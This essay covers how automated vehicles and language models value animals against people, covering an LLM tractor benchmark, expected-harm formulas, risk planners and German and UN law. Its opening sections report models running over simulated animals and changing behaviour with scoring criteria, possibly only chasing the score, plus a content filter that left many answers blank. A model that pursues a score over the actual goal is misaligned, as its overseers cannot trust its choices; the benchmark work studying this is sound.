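All nine language models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points. If each model's direction were random, the differences would all go the same way only about once in 256 times. The models also killed boars more often than pigs. Boars and pigs are the same species and presumably have similar welfare ranges, so a value based on what the animal can feel would not predict this difference. The researchers suggest that the models protect farm animals partly as property, but note that some wild animals may count as pests. They contrast the result with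 an earlier study by Jotautaitė and colleagues, in which language models tended to justify harm to farmed animals but not to others. The two studies use different categories, but a scale fitted to the earlier answers might well have valued boars above pigs.

### Putting a price on an animal

The researchers also varied the cost of swerving from 1 to 8 units with six of the language models. Four of them drove over significantly more animals as the cost rose. Claude Sonnet 5's rate went from 17% at 1 unit to 38.7% at 8.

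We can convert these figures into a value with a logistic model, which Brazilek and colleagues do not do. Let v be the value of an animal in units of fuel, f the cost of swerving and s the sensitivity to cost:

ln(P(spare)/P(kill)) = s(v − f).

The left side is 1.59 when the cost is 1 and 0.46 when it is 8. This gives s = 0.16 and v ≈ 11, so Claude Sonnet 5 would spare half of the animals if swerving cost about 11 units. This estimate is slightly above the range of costs tested, but its scale has a real zero and a unit, which the driving experiment lacked.

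Even so, the number depends on the wording of the instructions, which contained four lines about the tractor's controls left over from an earlier version of the game. None of the lines mentioned animals, though one repeated that the tractor could flatten anything except rocks without using extra fuel. When the researchers removed all four, Claude Sonnet 5 drove over about 3% of animals instead of 18%. If its sensitivity to fuel use stayed the same, the implied value of an animal rose from 11 to about 24 units of fuel. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate fell from 39% to 4%. Neutral text of the same length had no such effect, and no single line accounted for the change.

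### What a simulated game can show

HarvestBench harms no real people or animals, and the language models often describe it as a game or simulation. A person who would brake for a real pig might run over a simulated one to save time. The language models are told to act as though the shift were real, but they may not treat it as real. Using fuel also had mostly symbolic consequences, because no tractor ever ran out. The rates therefore don't measure how many animals a language model would kill on a real farm.

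A game is better suited to comparisons. The animals, the costs and the degree of realism are the same in both versions of the instructions, so the difference between 0.4% and 100% must come from the instructions. When told that the treatment of animals counted towards the score, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both drove over fewer than 1% of the animals. The language models may care about animals once the criterion reminds them to, or they may only be pursuing a score.

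The morality criterion also had little influence when none of the game's questions was directly about a harm. The tractors could take corn from a neighbour's field, and all nine language models took it with or without the criterion. The game's questions do identify every animal and offer a way around it, so a language model that had to notice the animal on its own might do worse than the results in the table.

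Language models don't always make a choice in HarvestBench. The researchers excluded Claude Opus 5 because a content filter left 26.5% of its encounters with animals unanswered. For the other language models, the game counted an invalid answer as driving on, though this happened only 0.2% of the time. In a real vehicle, someone would have to choose what happens when the model gives no answer.

### One scale or many

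If a language model has a value scale, numbers measured in one situation should predict its choices in another. In the experiment by Trhlik and colleagues, the broad order stayed the same, with the language models putting saving lives above money and money above debt whatever they were writing. But the exchange rates, which one would need to weigh a certain harm to a dog against a small risk to a person, varied. In HarvestBench even the order changes, since whether an animal counts for more than 2 units of fuel depends on the instructions.

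Choices within one situation fit a single scale closely, and they change systematically between situations, so the answers aren't arbitrary. The most plausible explanation is that a language model infers what matters from each task and applies that fairly consistently, producing a scale that fits the question within a broad order it already has. People do this to some extent too, as the effect of wording on Petrinovich and O'Neill's participants shows. Nobody has tested people on the tractor game, so we can't say how much less their choices would change.

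Developers can also train a language model to use a different scale of values. Mazeika and colleagues had a language model play the members of a citizens' assembly, with profiles drawn from American census data, and trained a smaller model on the assembly's choices. The smaller model's agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But they measured this with the same type of pairwise question, so it doesn't establish that the new values would carry over to other tasks. Anyone putting a language model in charge of a vehicle would have to measure its values with the vehicle's full operating instructions in place, and again whenever those instructions change.

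## Deciding by the lowest expected harm

A vehicle that has a value for everyone and everything on the road still needs a rule for choosing between actions whose results are uncertain. The usual proposal is to take the action with the lowest expected harm:

expected harm = p₁s₁v₁ + p₂s₂v₂ + … + pₙsₙvₙ.

For each person, animal or object, p is the probability that the action harms it, s is the severity of that harm on a scale from 0 (unharmed) to 1 (killed or destroyed), and v is its value. The car can estimate p by identifying what is ahead and predicting where it will move. It can estimate s with a formula fitted to past accidents. Someone has to choose v, because no sensor can measure it.

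Multiplying values by probabilities requires a scale with a true zero, which the coefficients from the 2017 driving experiment lack. If one action is certain to kill a dog and another has a 5% chance of killing a person, adding 10 to the values of both the dog and the person raises the expected harm of the first action by 10 and of the second by only 0.5, which can change the decision. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest adding the probabilities of injury to their regression models, but they would need data on choices in which those probabilities vary to fit such a model.

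### The dog and the 5% risk

In the case that Sütfeld and colleagues raise, the car can either kill a dog almost certainly or take a 5% risk of injuring a person. Let the dog's death count as 1, and let J be the harm of the injury in the same unit, which is the injury's severity times the person's value. Staying in lane then has an expected harm of 1, and swerving has one of 0.05 × J. The car should swerve only if

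0.05 × J < 1, or J < 20.

The car swerves only if the injury counts for less than the deaths of 20 dogs. The American values for 2018 implied that one person equals 1,050 dogs, so 20 dogs' deaths count for about 1.9% of a person's death. The car would swerve if the worst it could cause was a bruise, but probably not if it might break the person's leg. Most collisions could cause either, or worse. If one injured pedestrian in 50 dies, swerving carries a 0.1% chance of killing a person. That risk alone counts for as much as 1.05 dogs' deaths, so the car should stay in its lane even before we count the injuries that people survive.

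Now suppose the car could also steer into a fence. The repair would cost $2,000, or 0.2 dogs at $10,000 a dog, and the impact has a 1% chance of injuring a passenger as badly as the pedestrian. The best action depends on how bad the injury is:

| Action | Expected harm in dogs' deaths | J = 3 | J = 50 | J = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane and hit the dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| Swerve towards the pedestrian | 0.05J | **0.15** | 2.5 | 5 |
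| Hit the fence | 0.2 + 0.01J | 0.23 | **0.7** | 1.2 |

The fence is the best choice when J is between 5 and 80. For very minor injuries, though, the rule would have the car endanger a pedestrian partly to save the cost of a fence. This is one reason some people prefer rules that put people strictly first.

Finally, suppose the car's software gives a 10% probability that the dog is really a child, and that the car would kill whichever it is. If the child counts for 1,050 dogs, the expected harm of staying in lane becomes

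0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,050 = 105.9.

Swerving towards the pedestrian is now better than staying if J is below 2,118. Since even the pedestrian's death counts for only 1,050, the car should always leave its lane. It should choose the fence unless J is below 5.

A much smaller doubt can also change the decision. With J at 50 and no fence, the car should stay in its lane if the object is certainly a dog, but a probability of about 1 in 700 that it is a child is enough to make the car swerve. The dog's own value hardly matters by comparison, since making it ten times as large would raise the 105.9 only to 114. An engineer with limited time should therefore work on telling dogs from children before refining the value of a dog. The software that identifies the object should also pass its probabilities to the route planner, because a planner that receives only the most likely label, "dog", will ignore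 the possibility of a child.

### Values as a fallback

*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) was among the first papers to discuss how a vehicle's decisions before a crash might be programmed. Goodall concluded that automated vehicles would almost certainly crash, that their decisions before some crashes had a moral component, and that there was no obvious way to encode human morals in software. He proposed developing the software in phases as the technology allowed, starting with a rational approach and later adding artificial intelligence and a natural language requirement. According to Sütfeld and colleagues, he would use value-of-life scales where higher-level rules give the car no clear instruction.

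Under this proposal, the values would decide fewer cases than under a pure expected-harm rule. If a higher-level rule forbids any risk to a person for an animal's sake, it settles the case of the dog and the 5% risk without using the values. If the rule forbids only risks above 1%, it still rules out the 5% risk, but the values would decide a case with a 0.5% risk. The designers would have to choose that limit, and their choice could matter as much as the values.

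*Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (Goodall, 2014) applies the same thinking to ordinary driving. Because driving always carries some risk, an automated vehicle will probably assess that risk as it drives and decide how much risk to itself and others is acceptable. It may have to expose its passengers to a small risk to protect other road users from an equal or greater one. In later work, Goodall treats both routine driving decisions and unavoidable crashes as risk management, which means multiplying the size of each possible loss by its probability and comparing the totals. For example, a car may be waiting behind a truck that hides the traffic light. Moving to the next lane would show whether the light is green, but it carries a small risk of hitting a car that the sensors have missed.

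### A planner that weighs risks

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes working software that chooses a car's path by weighing the risks to everyone nearby. At each time step, the software generates many possible paths and calculates the risk to each road user on each path. It then sorts the paths into four levels of validity, gives each path in the best available level a penalty score, and follows the one with the lowest score until the next time step.

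A neural network predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is, and from this the planner calculates the probability of a collision. To estimate the harm, it first works out how abruptly the collision would change each party's speed:

Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α).

Here m and v are the masses and speeds of A and B, and α is the angle between them. If a 1,500 kg car at 10 metres per second hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5. A logistic formula then converts the change in speed and the area of impact into a harm between 0 and 1:

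H = 1/(1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area)).

The researchers fitted the coefficients to American crash records, with one set for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. H is the probability of a serious injury or worse. The researchers deliberately avoided deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong disability.

The planner multiplies the probability of a collision by H at each moment and uses the highest result as the road user's risk for the whole path. Adding the results together would count the same possible collision several times. A path whose risk exceeds a set maximum is allowed only if there is no better alternative. For example, if overtaking a cyclist would exceed this limit, the car would stay behind. For valid paths, the planner adds a penalty for risk to the penalties for discomfort and delay. If no path is valid, it compares paths by risk alone.

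The cost of risk combines four terms:

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R.

(The published formula has J_B again at the end, but the text makes clear that J_R is meant.)

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| J_B, total risk | The average risk of all road users |
| J_E, equality | The average difference in risk between two road users |
| J_M, the worst-off | The greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1 |
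| J_R, responsibility | Each road user's risk times their share of responsibility for it, from 0 to just under 1 |

Only the first term resembles the expected-harm rule, and the others can override it. Suppose a car is approaching a cyclist and can take one of two paths. The first carries a risk of 1% for the passenger and 5% for the cyclist, and the second carries 4% for the passenger and 3% for the cyclist. The first path has the lower total risk, 6% against 7%. But with equal weights, the first two terms add up to 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07 for the first path and 0.035 + 0.01 = 0.045 for the second, so the planner will take the second path if the other terms are the same. Many people would agree with that choice, since the cyclist is safer and the risk is more evenly shared.

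The same formula can also wrongly reject a change that lowers one person's risk without raising the other's. If the passenger and the cyclist each have a risk of 3%, the two terms add up to 0.03. If the car can lower the passenger's risk to 1% without affecting the cyclist, they add up to 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. The planner would reject this change because the increase in inequality outweighs the reduction in total risk. In this example, giving equality at most half the weight of total risk would prevent the rejection. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kirchmair and Paulo raised a related objection in 2023, that some of the planner's principles can directly oppose each other.

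The responsibility term also needs correcting. It is supposed to give less weight to people who caused the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules, without ever making the car target them. But the printed formula divides total risk by the number of road users and not the responsibility term, J_R. Among five road users, someone with a responsibility of 0.5 and a risk of R then contributes 0.2R − 0.5R = −0.3R to these two terms, so raising that person's risk would lower the cost. Presumably the researchers meant to divide both terms by the number of road users.

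### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, with equal weights for the principles. They compared it with a selfish version that minimized only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they looked at the 100 highest for each group. The car's own risk was about the same with the ethical planner as with the selfish one, but other road users faced less risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

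The accidents in the simulation are weaker evidence because there were few to compare. Pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much total harm with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. The simulated road users did not react to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility term out of the test. They do not recommend particular weights or a maximum risk, and write that society should agree on these.

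The planner gives every person equal weight, whatever their age or sex, and leaves out damage to property. The paper does not mention animals, and a collision that hurts no human has a harm of 0. In the case of the dog and the 5% risk, the risk calculation would therefore favour killing the dog unless the impact endangered the passengers. On valid paths, however, the planner weighs small risks to people against the passengers' comfort and travel time, so it implicitly gives some weight to a minute's delay but none to a dog. *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* proposes a similar risk calculation but calls comfort and mobility subordinate.

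### Whose estimate of the risk

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the earlier planner considers risk only from the car's point of view. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot may have exact positions for both vehicles, while the other driver is unaware of it. A collision would also harm the two road users differently. Their planner therefore estimates the risk of each encounter twice, once from the car's perspective and once from the other road user's. It can minimize the first estimate (egoistic), the second (altruistic) or the average of the two (collective).

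In 683 simulated scenarios of merging, turning at junctions and highway driving, the collective version raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% compared with the egoistic version and lowered the risk of each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic version did worst overall because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective version did.

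The collective version accelerated and merged into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, and slowed down and merged behind them when they were less certain. This is an advantage over a planner that simply keeps its distance. However, the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and those drivers again did not react to the car. The percentages also describe an abstract measure that combines the probability of a collision with its energy, not changes in the number of injuries. Like the earlier planner, this one has no separate values for animals or property.

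### The helmeted cyclist

Other things being equal, a car that minimizes expected harm would hit whoever is best protected. Sütfeld and colleagues point out that this could punish cyclists for wearing a helmet. Suppose that a car must hit one of two cyclists, and that the expected severity is 0.3 for the one with a helmet and 0.5 for the one without. If their lives are given the same value, the car would hit the one with the helmet.

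Wearing a helmet would still make sense, since it helps in every fall and very few cyclists will ever be one of two possible victims. The objection is that the car takes advantage of one person's precaution to protect someone who took none. One remedy is to ignore helmets. This would be fairer, but if the car then picked a cyclist at random, the expected severity of injury would rise from 0.3 to 0.4. Another is to hold the cyclist without a helmet partly responsible. To reverse the decision, the car would have to discount that cyclist's risk by more than 40%, which seems harsh where riding without a helmet is legal.

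Ignoring helmets is the better remedy. Sütfeld and colleagues argue that such corrections are easy in a value-of-life model, because each number has a clear meaning and designers can remove a factor or impose a rule on top. The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues has no term for helmets, but it does estimate less harm for people inside vehicles than for cyclists, so it may steer towards a well-protected driver. That is easier to defend than steering towards a cyclist because they wear a helmet, since the driver's vehicle also endangers the cyclist.

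### The same error in every car

Sütfeld and colleagues also warn that the same algorithm may run in millions of cars, which multiplies the effect of any bias. For instance, developers might value their passengers' time slightly too highly, so their cars pass cyclists a little too closely. Suppose this adds one in a billion to the chance of killing a cyclist on each pass. A million cars that each pass ten cyclists a day would make 3.65 billion passes a year and kill between three and four more people on average.

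Human drivers misjudge distances, but some pass too closely and others leave more room than they need, so their mistakes partly cancel out. A fleet running the same software errs in the same direction every time. Its developers can correct every car with one update, but only if someone compares accidents across the whole fleet, because no single car's record would reveal the error.

### Are such dilemmas too rare to matter?

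Some engineers doubt that self-driving cars need to weigh harms at all. Sütfeld and colleagues cite Johansson and Nilsson, who claim that these cars will adjust their speed and driving style to always handle unexpected events safely. Sütfeld and colleagues reply that such a car would have to drive so cautiously that owners might switch the system off and other drivers might overtake recklessly. They add that a distracted driver could still swerve into its lane. Because there are over a billion cars in the world, they expect critical situations every day.

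Another worry is that a car about to crash knows too little to compare outcomes. Sütfeld and colleagues see uncertainty as a reason to use probabilities, because fixed categories will either miss some combinations of circumstances or need arbitrary boundaries. But the car's probabilities can be badly wrong, and in the example above a doubt of 1 in 700 was enough to change the decision. The engineers are right to the extent that braking hard in lane is probably as good a choice as any when the totals for two actions differ by less than the likely error in the estimates.

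Their objection is much weaker against ordinary driving. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, criticize ethicists for discussing only the severity of collisions that are sure to happen, and engineers for trying only to make collisions less likely. Every manoeuvre in everyday traffic redistributes risk, which depends on both severity and probability. For example, if a car passes a cyclist at a distance of one metre, it might have a 20 in a billion chance of killing the cyclist and a 2 in a billion chance of killing an oncoming driver. If it passes half a metre further out, the chances might be 8 and 6 in a billion. Under the expected-harm rule, the car should take the wider pass, because the total falls from 22 to 14 in a billion. But the wider pass triples the risk to the oncoming driver, who has no say in it. An engineer who sets the passing distance makes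 this trade-off even if nobody calculates it.

Some evidence suggests that people accept such trade-offs. A preprint by Krügel reports that participants wanted more than collision avoidance and were willing to take risks themselves for the benefit of others. However, people also care about more than harm. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, asked professional ethicists and laypeople to judge ordinary traffic scenes that were not life-threatening. The driver's apparent character strongly and consistently affected their judgements, while whether there was a collision had a less robust effect. A car could therefore minimize expected harm and still drive in a way that people consider wrong.

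The same question arises in ordinary traffic when a car brakes hard for a dog, because the vehicle behind may hit the car. If the chance that this kills someone is 1 in 2,000, the expected-harm rule allows the car to brake only if a person counts for fewer than 2,000 dogs. Engineers who decide how hard a car should brake for a dog are therefore also judging how much a dog is worth compared with a person.

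## Putting people strictly first, in rules and in law

Engineers could try to avoid judging how many dogs a person is worth by having the car protect people first and consider animals only when the choice makes no difference to people. This is strict priority. Let H(a) be the expected harm to people from an action a, A(a) the expected harm to animals and D(a) the expected damage to property. The car prefers action a to action b if

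- H(a) < H(b), or
- H(a) = H(b) and A(a) < A(b), or
- H(a) = H(b), A(a) = A(b) and D(a) < D(b).

The rule does not convert the three quantities into a common unit, so nobody has to set an exchange rate between people and dogs or between dogs and fences. It does need values within each rank. Calculating H requires deciding how many broken legs are as bad as a death, and calculating A requires deciding how a dog compares with a deer.

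If the car knows exactly what each action will do, and hitting the fence hurts nobody in the car, strict priority gives the answers most people would expect. The car hits the fence rather than the dog, and the dog rather than the pedestrian. If it must instead choose between hitting the dog and taking a 5% risk of injuring a person, it hits the dog, even if the worst possible injury is a bruise.

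### Why the lower ranks almost never count

Risks can take any value between 0 and 1, so two actions will almost never carry exactly the same risk to people. Suppose a passenger has a 3.000 in a million chance of dying if the car hits a dog and a 3.001 in a million chance if it hits a fence. Under strict priority, the car must kill the dog, or even a hundred dogs, to spare the passenger an extra risk of one in a billion. If the two risks were reversed, the car would hit the fence, but only because that was minutely safer for the passenger, so the dog's life would not affect the decision in either case.

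No car can estimate risks to one part in a billion, so many of these choices would depend on errors in its estimates. The rule also can't work for a whole journey. Most trips add some risk to people, so a car that ranked travel time and comfort strictly below safety would stay parked.

Giving people a very large value does not exactly reproduce strict priority. If a person counts for a billion dogs, the expected-harm formula still accepts a risk of less than one in a billion of killing a person to save a dog, and no finite value is large enough for every possible difference in risk. But if the software rounds every risk to people to the nearest millionth, the smallest difference that counts is one in a million. If no action can kill more than ten dogs, a value of just over ten million dogs per person then leads to the same choices as strict priority.

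### Ignoring negligible risks

The obvious repair is a threshold below which a risk to people counts as negligible. How well it works depends on how one applies it. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and the car has three options:

| Action | Risk of killing a person | Dogs killed |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 |
| Y | 0.6 in a million | 1 |
| Z | 1.2 in a million | 0 |

One could treat two actions as tied on human harm when their risks differ by less than the threshold. Y is then better than X, because they tie and Y kills fewer dogs. Z is better than Y for the same reason. But X is better than Z, because their risks differ by more than one in a million, so the car has no best option.

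Treating every risk below one in a million as zero removes the cycle, and the car chooses Y. This version fails when the car cannot avoid a background risk. If every option carries a risk of at least three in a million, none counts as zero, and the smallest differences between them again determine the car's choice.

A third version finds the lowest human risk available and permits any action within one in a million of it. The car again chooses Y. If another vehicle then blocks X, the lowest available risk rises to 0.6 in a million, which brings Z within the limit, and the car switches to Z. It is odd that the car's choice changes when it loses an option it was not going to take. Still, this version always gives an answer and handles background risk, so it seems the best of the three.

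Every version brings back an exchange rate. A car that accepts an extra risk of killing a person of up to one in a million to save a dog, and refuses anything higher, treats one person as equal to a million dogs. A threshold of 1 in 1,050 would match the American values for 2018. Because the threshold is fixed, the implied rate also changes with what is at stake. If the car could save a hundred dogs and still refused any risk above one in a million, it would be treating one person as equal to a hundred million dogs.

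At the other extreme, the car may accept a risk of nearly one in a million to avoid a scratch that costs $1 to repair. This puts the value of a statistical life at about $1 million, far below the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation uses. A rule meant to put people first can therefore protect them less than the expected-harm formula does. Designers could lower the threshold for smaller losses, but they would then have to decide how much risk each kind of loss justifies, which is the judgement they wanted to avoid.

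Negligible risks can also add up. In the earlier example, cars overtake cyclists 3.65 billion times a year. If each pass carried an avoidable risk of death of just under one in a million, the fleet would kill about 3,650 more people a year, though no single decision would break the rule. Risk can also build up within one manoeuvre if the car replans several times a second and accepts a small risk each time. A limit on the total risk per car or per year would prevent this. But the car could then use up its permitted risk, so someone would have to decide which animals justified using some of it.

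Strict priority survives only as a limit on how much danger a person may face for the sake of animals or things. Under the expected-harm formula, with one person weighted as 1,050 dogs, saving 53 dogs justifies a 5% risk of killing someone. If the rule instead forbids any such risk above one in a million, no number of dogs can justify a 5% risk. Anyone who finds the first result unacceptable has a reason to prefer the threshold, even though it also contains an exchange rate.

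### Ranked goals in a controller

Engineers can build such a ranking into model predictive control, a method in which the car repeatedly plans its steering and braking for the next few seconds, carries out the first part of the plan and then plans again. The usual version gives each plan a single score. A lexicographic version solves several problems in order:

1. Find the lowest harm to people that any plan can achieve.
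2. Among the plans that achieve it, or come within a set tolerance of it, find the lowest harm to animals.
3. Among the plans that also achieve that, find the least damage to property.

With a tolerance of one in a million, this is the third version of the threshold rule, and the car in the example chooses Y. The tolerance determines how much danger people face for the sake of animals. Solving several problems instead of one also takes more computing time, which matters when the car has only a fraction of a second to decide.

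Much of this engineering work ranks driving rules, which need not correspond to kinds of victim. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) concerns plans that break ranked rules as little as possible, with the rules written in a formal language for statements about time. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) converts rulebooks, which are strictly ordered sets of driving rules, into a single adjustable score, the same kind of conversion as valuing one person at ten million dogs. *Blameless and Optimal Control under Prioritized Safety Constraints* (2023) presents an algorithm for finding "blamelessly optimal" control sequences when safety requirements are ranked by priority.

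The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues applies strict priority between its levels of validity and weighted penalties within each level. This seems sensible, since strict priority handles the large risks and leaves only the small ones to the weights.

### People before animals in German law

Germany's approach goes back to *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of an Ethics Commission that the transport minister appointed in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the commission. The seventh of the report's twenty rules gives human life top priority in hazards that the car cannot avoid. Under this rule, programmers must make the car accept damage to animals or property if this can prevent personal injury.

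The commission had doubts about putting this into a general rule. A car that hits a road tanker to spare a pedestrian damages only property at first, but the tanker may spill its oil. The collapse of a city's power grid would be worse. Strict priority can handle such cases if H includes the people the spill or power cut would later hurt. The commission accepts that the car would have to estimate these effects. It kept the simple rule because engineers could implement it and it seemed likely to reduce accidents in most cases.

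Animals come next, but only if personal injury "can be ruled out". Protecting highly developed animals should then always take priority over simple, calculable damage to property. Taken literally, this condition would almost never be met, because a car that hits a fence or brakes hard for a dog always puts someone at slight risk. The commission presumably meant that injury must be very unlikely, but it did not name the threshold this requires. The word "calculable" also suggests that very large or unpredictable damage might outweigh an animal, in which case the priority of animals over property isn't quite strict.

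German criminal law is more explicit about degrees of risk. A driver who runs over sheep to avoid a child can plead necessity. The court then has to compare the interests at stake and the degree of danger to each.

The commission approves of automated driving if it causes less harm than human drivers do, and it accepts that some risk will remain. When it discusses whether people may override the automation, it writes that "There is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom." Its strict priority for people therefore applies only once a hazard has become unavoidable, not to driving as a whole. This allows cars to drive despite some risk to people, but it leaves open how to treat the many cases between ordinary driving and an unavoidable hazard, such as a car that could brake gently for a dog with another vehicle close behind.

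Parliament turned part of this into law in 2021. The provision on accidents comes from the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the government's bill to amend the Road Traffic Act, which the Bundestag passed with some changes on 20 May 2021. Section 1e requires an autonomous vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that

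- aims to avoid and reduce harm,
- takes account of the importance of the different legal interests if it must harm one or another, with human life as the highest priority, and
- gives no further weight to personal characteristics if it must endanger one human life or another.

The second point is narrower than the commission's rule because it puts only human life first, while the commission also put personal injury ahead of animals and property. Under the Act, a broken leg is one of the interests whose importance the system must consider, and the provision does not mention animals. A manufacturer could therefore argue that the Act allows finite values for minor injuries, animals and property, as long as nothing outweighs a life. The German government weakens that argument by referring to the commission's seventh rule in its official reasons. Neither text states how small a risk to life must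 be before the car may consider other interests.

The bill contains another rule that protects only people. When the vehicle cannot continue by itself, a person outside it, called the technical supervisor, can instruct it to carry out a manoeuvre. The vehicle must refuse if the manoeuvre would endanger people, whether or not they are taking part in traffic. Since almost every manoeuvre endangers someone a little, this rule also makes sense only if there is a threshold of risk, which the bill does not state.

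### Age, sex and the number of victims

The commission strictly prohibits distinctions by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution, and the government repeats this list in its reasons for the 2021 bill. These rules permit a model that gives every person the same value and assigns other values to animals and objects. They exclude the obstacle model from the 2017 driving experiment, which valued the boy above the man, at least as a guide for choosing between the two. They also exclude using the Swedish survey's weights for age. The driving experiment's cluster model comes closer to complying because it gives each individual person the same value, but its finite gap between people and animals may not give human life the required priority.

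A car could still favour people by age indirectly. An old pedestrian is more likely than a young one to die in the same collision, so if the car uses estimated age to predict the severity of an injury, the expected-harm formula will tend to protect the older person. If the car uses age to estimate how many years each person has left, the formula will protect the younger. The Act bars weighting by personal characteristics, so the safer reading is that both uses of age are unlawful in a choice between lives. Distinguishing pedestrians from people inside a vehicle is easier to defend, since it depends on people's location rather than their personal characteristics.

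The rules are less clear about whether the number of people harmed should count. Sütfeld and colleagues rightly describe the commission as inconclusive on this. Its ninth rule prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable. The Act's provision does not mention numbers, and the size of a group is not a personal characteristic of anyone in it.

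The commission's caution stems from a 2006 ruling in which the Federal Constitutional Court rejected a law that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. According to the Ethics Commission, the court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims, because this would reduce those sacrificed to mere instruments. The commission says that lawyers and ethicists disagree about this position, but that legislators should observe it.

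The commission distinguishes the car from the plane because whoever orders the plane shot down knows which people will die, while programmers make their rule before anyone knows who the victims will be. A rule that minimizes the number of victims could then be in everyone's interest, just as compulsory vaccination lowers everyone's risk beforehand even though it harms a few people.

Suppose a car is heading for three people in its lane and could steer towards one person in the next lane. If four people are equally likely to be in any of the four positions, each has a 75% chance of dying if the car stays in its lane and a 25% chance if it changes lanes. All four would choose in advance a rule that the car changes lanes. But someone who always cycles alone is never among the three, so in accidents of this type changing lanes raises her chance of dying from zero to 100%. The commission requires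 the programming to reduce the risk to every road user equally, which will be hard on real roads because some people travel alone much more than others.

The commission also refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It says the answer may differ if several lives are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many the car can save. Its members could not agree on such cases and asked for further study. They did agree that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved. A car should therefore not steer onto the sidewalk and hit a bystander to save its passengers, even if there are several.

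Probabilities make the issue harder. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2020), in *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, gives an example of the information a car might have. If it stays in lane, each of three pedestrians has some probability of death or injury, and if it turns onto the sidewalk, a single pedestrian has an 85% chance of injury and a 55% chance of death. Suppose each of the three has a 30% chance of dying. A rule that minimizes expected deaths then favours turning, since staying leads to 0.9 expected deaths and turning to 0.55. But a rule that protects whoever is worst off favours staying, because the person in most danger faces a 30% risk of death if the car stays and 55% if it turns. Both rules treat people equally, regardless of age or sex, and the Act's wording does not settle which one applies. In this particular case, the commission's protection of people who are not involved would keep the car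 off the sidewalk.

Von Ungern-Sternberg also points out that software for limiting accidents will usually be avoiding property damage or injuries, and will rarely have to choose between lives. German law is most detailed about choices between lives. For the more common case of weighing a small risk to a person against a larger harm to an animal or object, the Act requires only that the system take into account how important each interest is.

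### European and UN rules

The German government presented its law as a temporary measure until the European Union harmonized the rules, because EU vehicle approval then assumed that every vehicle had a driver. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) followed in August 2022 and set uniform procedures and technical specifications for approving the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles.

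Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the rules on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they are meant to set common safety requirements and a shared method for checking that vehicles meet them. Manufacturers must document a case that their system is safe, instead of only passing a fixed set of tests.

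According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a draft of the UN's technical regulation requires that the driving system not cause a collision and, if it cannot avoid one, that it "aim to mitigate its severity". The requirement does not rank victims. A manufacturer could meet it with strict priority, with the expected-harm formula or simply by reducing the force of the impact. Unlike the German Act, it does not by itself exclude values that differ by age or sex.

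Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that, under the January draft, a system must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. This standard could cover animals without assigning them a value, because a careful driver brakes for a dog when it is safe. It would not help much in close cases, since careful drivers presumably disagree about how much risk to accept for a dog.

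Experts are still discussing whether the rules should protect animals explicitly. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), an expert from the organization Sentient Futures proposed in May 2026 that the definition of "other road user" include animals. Other experts noted that the draft already described the behaviour of animals in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some asked whether the change would require cars to respond to insects. The group postponed the question to a meeting in July.

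A related proposal for the official guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would count both children and animals as road users who cannot be expected to follow traffic rules. It groups them by predictability and does not rank them. This is reasonable for detection and for keeping a safe distance, because a car should be ready for either to run into the road, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which to hit. If the UN rules did protect dogs and children in the same category, manufacturers would need a separate rule that puts the child first, such as the one in German law.

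Two further proposals, both listed on GlobalAutoRegs, concern situations in which nobody has to choose between victims. One would add animals to the examples of what a car may meet in test scenarios. The other would name animals and children as safety-relevant objects, including when they are beside the road or underneath the vehicle. For example, a parked car can avoid hurting a cat underneath it by waiting a few seconds, at no risk to anyone, but only if its sensors can detect the cat and its software treats an animal there as a reason not to move.

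## Whether lives can be measured on one scale

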